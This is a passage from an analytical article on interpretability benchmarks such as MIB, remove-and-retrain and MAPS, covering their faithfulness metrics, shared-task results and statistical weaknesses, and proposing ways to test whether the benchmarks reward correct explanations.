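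The four tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions. The five models are four ordinary ones (GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B) and an InterpBench transformer with a known circuit for the first task. Anyone can enter a method, and the organisers score it on test questions that entrants cannot see.

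For circuits, the starting point is faithfulness, defined in the same way as Hanna and colleagues' F, which is 1 for a circuit that does as well as the full model. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model, and the benchmark summarises the results in two numbers:

CPR = area under the curve of F against circuit size

CMD = area between that curve and the line F = 1

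CPR stands for "circuit performance ratio" and CMD for "circuit-model distance". If F is 1 at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If F is 2 at every size, CPR improves to 2, but CMD worsens to 1. CPR is therefore higher for circuits that outperform the model, for example because they leave out components that work against the right answer. This makes CPR useful for finding what helps the model with a task, while CMD is better suited to studying how the model works, including its mistakes.

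Researchers competed on the benchmark in a 2025 shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight new circuit methods from three teams, along with older ones. Most of the older methods are versions of *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection's value instead of running the model again for every swap. The versions differ in the value they swap in. EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the original value and the replacement. The table shows results for the names task.

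| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2: CMD (lower is better) | GPT-2: CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | – |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP, optimised constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| EAP, contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| Average of four methods | – | 0.03 | 2.43 |
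| Filtered connections | – | 0.02 | 1.89 |

The last two rows are new entries. One averages the scores from three versions of EAP and a pruning method. The other discards connections whose effect changes sign across resamples of the training data.

Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. It also depends on the model. Filtering connections gave the lowest CMD on GPT-2, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP with contrasting prompts. Another new method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task.

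The known circuit makes it possible to check the benchmark's results against each other. Its column shows how well a method's scores separate true connections from false ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. EAP with average values scored 0.78 and EAP with contrasting prompts scored 0.73, yet on GPT-2 the CMD of EAP with average values was almost ten times as high. EAP-IG on inputs did worst of the five on the known circuit but was among the best on GPT-2.

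Part of the reason may be that MIB computes faithfulness with values from contrasting prompts, which favours methods that make their estimates the same way. The differences on the known circuit could also be noise, since they come from one small network and even the random entry was 0.06 away from its expected score. But the table does not support the assumption that the most faithful circuit is the most correct one.

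CMD also depends little on small circuits. A random ranking gets about 0.75, the area expected if F stayed at 0 for every circuit up to half the model and then rose linearly to 1 for the whole model. If the benchmark does measure circuit size on a linear scale, circuits below 1 per cent of the model, which a person would have some hope of understanding, account for only a hundredth of the curve's length.

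The leaderboard has stayed open since the shared task, whose standings date from November 2025. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists a few later results on its page *Multiple-Choice Question Answering on Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) MCQA (standard)*. In the entries for February 2026, EAP-IG on inputs still ranks first, ahead of a newer method called Circuit Fingerprint. But two of the three models on the page are not in MIB, so these results do not extend the official standings.

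### Scoring the location of a variable

In the other track, the entrant supplies a *featurizer*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into new coordinates, and says which coordinates hold the variable. The benchmark then swaps those coordinates between prompts and computes interchange-intervention accuracy.

For addition, the variable is the carried 1. Suppose the model is adding 12 and 34, and the researcher swaps in the carry from 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 = 12, that carry is 1. If the chosen coordinates hold only the carry, the model should answer 56 instead of 46.

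This track also uses RAVEL, a set of prompts about cities. For instance, a swap from Tokyo to Paris should change the city's continent without changing its country or language. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B as percentages, averaged over layers.

| Features swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| New method with a small non-linearity | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
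| New method with an added MLP | 83 | 70 | 72 | – |
| Selected units | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder latents | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| The layer's whole activity | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues pointed out that sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own units. Methods that learned their coordinates from examples of the variable did best, partly because distributed alignment search and its two extensions train on the kind of swap that the benchmark uses as a test.

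A method can pass the easiest test without finding the right features. In the multiple-choice task, one of the two variables is the answer itself, and swapping a layer's whole activity changes that answer as expected 99 or 100 per cent of the time in the best layer. The task's hidden test set has only 50 questions. If these were independent trials, a score of 90 per cent would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

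### Removing pixels

Methods that explain image networks usually return an attribution map, which scores each pixel's importance to the network's decision. One way to test a map is to replace the highest-scoring pixels with grey and see whether the network fails. But the altered image is unlike the training data, so the network might fail for that reason rather than because the pixels mattered.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution in 2018 called *remove and retrain*. They removed the supposedly important pixels from all the images, trained a new network on the result, and compared its loss of accuracy with that of networks trained on images with random pixels removed. Many popular methods did no better than random removal. Only two did better, and both combine maps from many noisy copies of the image.

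Retraining the network on images with pixels removed means those images are no longer strange to it, but the test then measures which pixels are informative, and these may differ from the ones a particular network uses. If the retrained network does well, the remaining pixels contain enough information to recognise the object. The original network may still have relied on the removed ones.

### Asking people

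Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, turned the test round by keeping the important pixels and removing the rest. They also showed the resulting images to people. MAPS, or "masked attribution-based probing of strategies", has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for each image, using one network and one attribution method.
2. Make masked images that show only the pixels with the highest scores, at several cutoffs.
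3. Measure how often people, or another network, recognise the object in each masked image.
4. Correlate these accuracies, image by image, with the accuracies on the full images.

The last step is there because high accuracy is too easy to achieve. When Muzellec and colleagues showed people whole objects with the background removed, accuracy was 0.93, but the correlation with the full images was only 0.38. People recognised the objects easily, but the mask had changed which images were hard.

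Before testing people, the team checked the procedure on 11 networks and 12 attribution methods. For each target network, they found the network that behaved most like it. They measured how similar the two networks' attribution maps were under each method, and called this the ground truth. Then, as if they could not see inside the target, they compared only how well the two networks recognised the masked images. If the procedure works, methods that give the two networks similar maps should also lead to similar patterns of accuracy. For ResNet-50, the correlation between the two measures was 0.70, and most other targets gave similar results. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the team reported them at whichever cutoff gave the highest value.

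Noise Tunnel Saliency, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, had the best average score across all the networks. Its masked images produced a correlation of 0.73 between the two networks' accuracies. Input × Gradient and integrated gradients came next. Deconvolution came last, with 0.66, so the scores cover a narrow range.

In the main experiment, people saw a picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. The pictures were made from 40 photographs, masked according to ConvNeXt, the network whose behaviour was closest to people's. With Noise Tunnel Saliency, accuracy was at least 0.84 even when only 5 per cent of the pixels were visible. People did significantly better on the MAPS images than on images from *Bubbles*, an older technique that finds which parts of an image people need by revealing random patches over many trials. The correlation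 with the full images was also higher for MAPS, but not significantly so (p = 0.07). Bubbles had needed about 36,000 trials for the same 40 photographs.

The evidence that the best method beats the worst is weaker than reported. Muzellec and colleagues compared ConvNeXt's accuracy on its own masked images with people's accuracy on the full ones, and reported a better match for Noise Tunnel Saliency than for Deconvolution (t = 1.888, p = 0.009). With 5 degrees of freedom, this t gives a p of about 0.06 at best. The test also treats six cutoffs as independent observations, although they use the same 40 photographs and each mask contains all the pixels of the stricter ones.

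The same comparison, with another network in place of ConvNeXt, gave p-values of 0.019 for the behaviour of two macaques and 0.017 for recordings from their inferior temporal cortex. Those tests have the same weakness, but all three results point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. Only the best and worst methods reached this stage, so the ranking of the other ten depends on networks alone.

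### Does a good explanation have to fit people?

Muzellec and colleagues use MAPS for two purposes. The first is to find out which parts of an image people rely on, using a network's attribution map as the hypothesis. People's accuracy is the right evidence for this, whether or not the map accurately describes the network. The second is to choose between attribution methods, and they suggest judging the quality of an explanation by how well it aligns with biological data. This also assumes that an explanation of a network is more likely to be right if it fits people too.

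Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes mainly by the sky around them. A correct attribution map would mark the sky, but it would score badly because people who see only a patch of sky cannot tell an aeroplane from a bird. A method that wrongly marked the wings would score well. Muzellec and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the network that behaves most like people, but a network can make choices similar to people's on ordinary photographs and still use different cues.

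The check on networks does not remove the problem, because its ground truth is the similarity between two maps, not the accuracy of either. A method that ignored the network and traced the edges in the image would produce the same map for any two networks, and its masked images would probably affect both in similar ways. This worry is realistic, because some saliency maps still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. Hooker and colleagues guarded against it by including an edge detector among their baselines, but the twelve methods in MAPS do not include one.

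### The benchmarks compared

The table shows how each benchmark does on five of the checks from earlier sections. "Competing explanations" means the benchmark checks for other explanations that fit equally well, and "new predictions" means it tests an explanation on something other than the data used to find it.

| Benchmark | Null models | Competing explanations | Uncertainty | New predictions | Repeated training runs |
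|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench circuit in MIB | Random ranking | Answer key decides | Not in the standings | No | One network |
| INJ | Random units | Answer key decides | Standard errors and corrected tests | No, but DEL adds lesions | New planting for each sentence |
| MIB, ordinary models | Random circuits | No | Not in the standings | New prompts, same tasks | One copy of each model |
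| Hooker and colleagues | Random pixels, edge detector | No | Average of five runs | New images | Five networks per condition |
| MAPS | None among the twelve methods | No | Error bars and tests | New images, people, monkeys, neurons | Compares maps across runs |

None of the five benchmarks tests its methods on a network that lacks the mechanism, the control that exposed the problem with the sentiment probes in BERT. Random units and random circuits are weaker controls. INJ already has a suitable null model, the original model before the researchers planted the sentence. For MIB, the null model would be one with random weights.

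Some gaps in the table are more serious than others. Looking for competing explanations is less necessary when a benchmark has an answer key, and repeated training matters most for claims about networks in general. Barez and colleagues also see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a five-dimension framework.

### High scores for wrong explanations

In the small network that computes A OR B, a circuit can get a perfect score on MIB while leaving out half the mechanism. If the input is 1 and the contrasting input is 0, the circuits {A} and {B} each output 1, as the full network does, so each has a faithfulness of 1. A method that returned either circuit would get this score, which would not reflect that the two circuits disagree.

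In the causal variable track, a featurizer might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about the winning entries, citing Sutter and colleagues' result that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. They ask for more controls to show that the variables are really in the model. It is encouraging that the simpler of the two new methods scored as well as the more flexible one, which adds an MLP. If the gains came from flexibility alone, the more flexible method should have scored higher. But the simpler method also contains a non-linearity, so running both on random networks would be a much better test.

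This track also fixes the algorithm in advance. Entrants have to find the carried 1, but they don't have to test whether the model might add numbers in some other way that fits the swaps equally well. The scores for addition suggest that this is worth testing. On Gemma, distributed alignment search reached only 35 per cent in its best layer, no higher than swapping the layer's whole activity. Either the method failed to find the carry or the model does not use one, and the benchmark cannot distinguish the two.

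Hidden test questions prevent a method from memorising answers, but they do not solve any of these problems, because a method can generalise perfectly to new prompts and still describe the wrong mechanism on all of them.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Researchers can test a benchmark by scoring explanations whose correctness they already know. For example, they could take the true circuit of an InterpBench network and replace more and more of its connections with false ones. The score should fall steadily. They could also score explanations designed to be plausible but wrong, such as a circuit that includes only one of two redundant pathways, or the output of an edge detector in place of an attribution map. If these score as well as the correct explanations, the benchmark cannot support claims about correctness in cases of that kind.

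Most of what is needed to test whether faithfulness predicts accuracy already exists. MIB computes faithfulness for ordinary models and accuracy for a network with a known circuit. Computing both scores on the same networks, for many networks with planted circuits and many methods, would show how often the more faithful of two circuits is also the more accurate. The published standings don't show this because they compare the two scores only across different networks.

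Researchers should also check whether the ranking changes when they retrain the networks, resample the prompts or replace missing values in another way. If it does, a method's rank reflects those choices more than the method itself. Chang and colleagues ran some checks of this kind for INJ, and the results held for other random choices of units and for sentences from later years.

Finally, a score is useful only if it predicts something beyond the benchmark. Success at a practical task may not show that an explanation is correct. Chang and colleagues cite a finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that success in editing a fact does not correlate with having located it. A fairer test would give one group of researchers explanations from a high-scoring method and another group explanations from a low-scoring one, then ask both to predict the effects of interventions that neither method used. If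 the first group did no better, the higher score would not have identified the more useful explanations.
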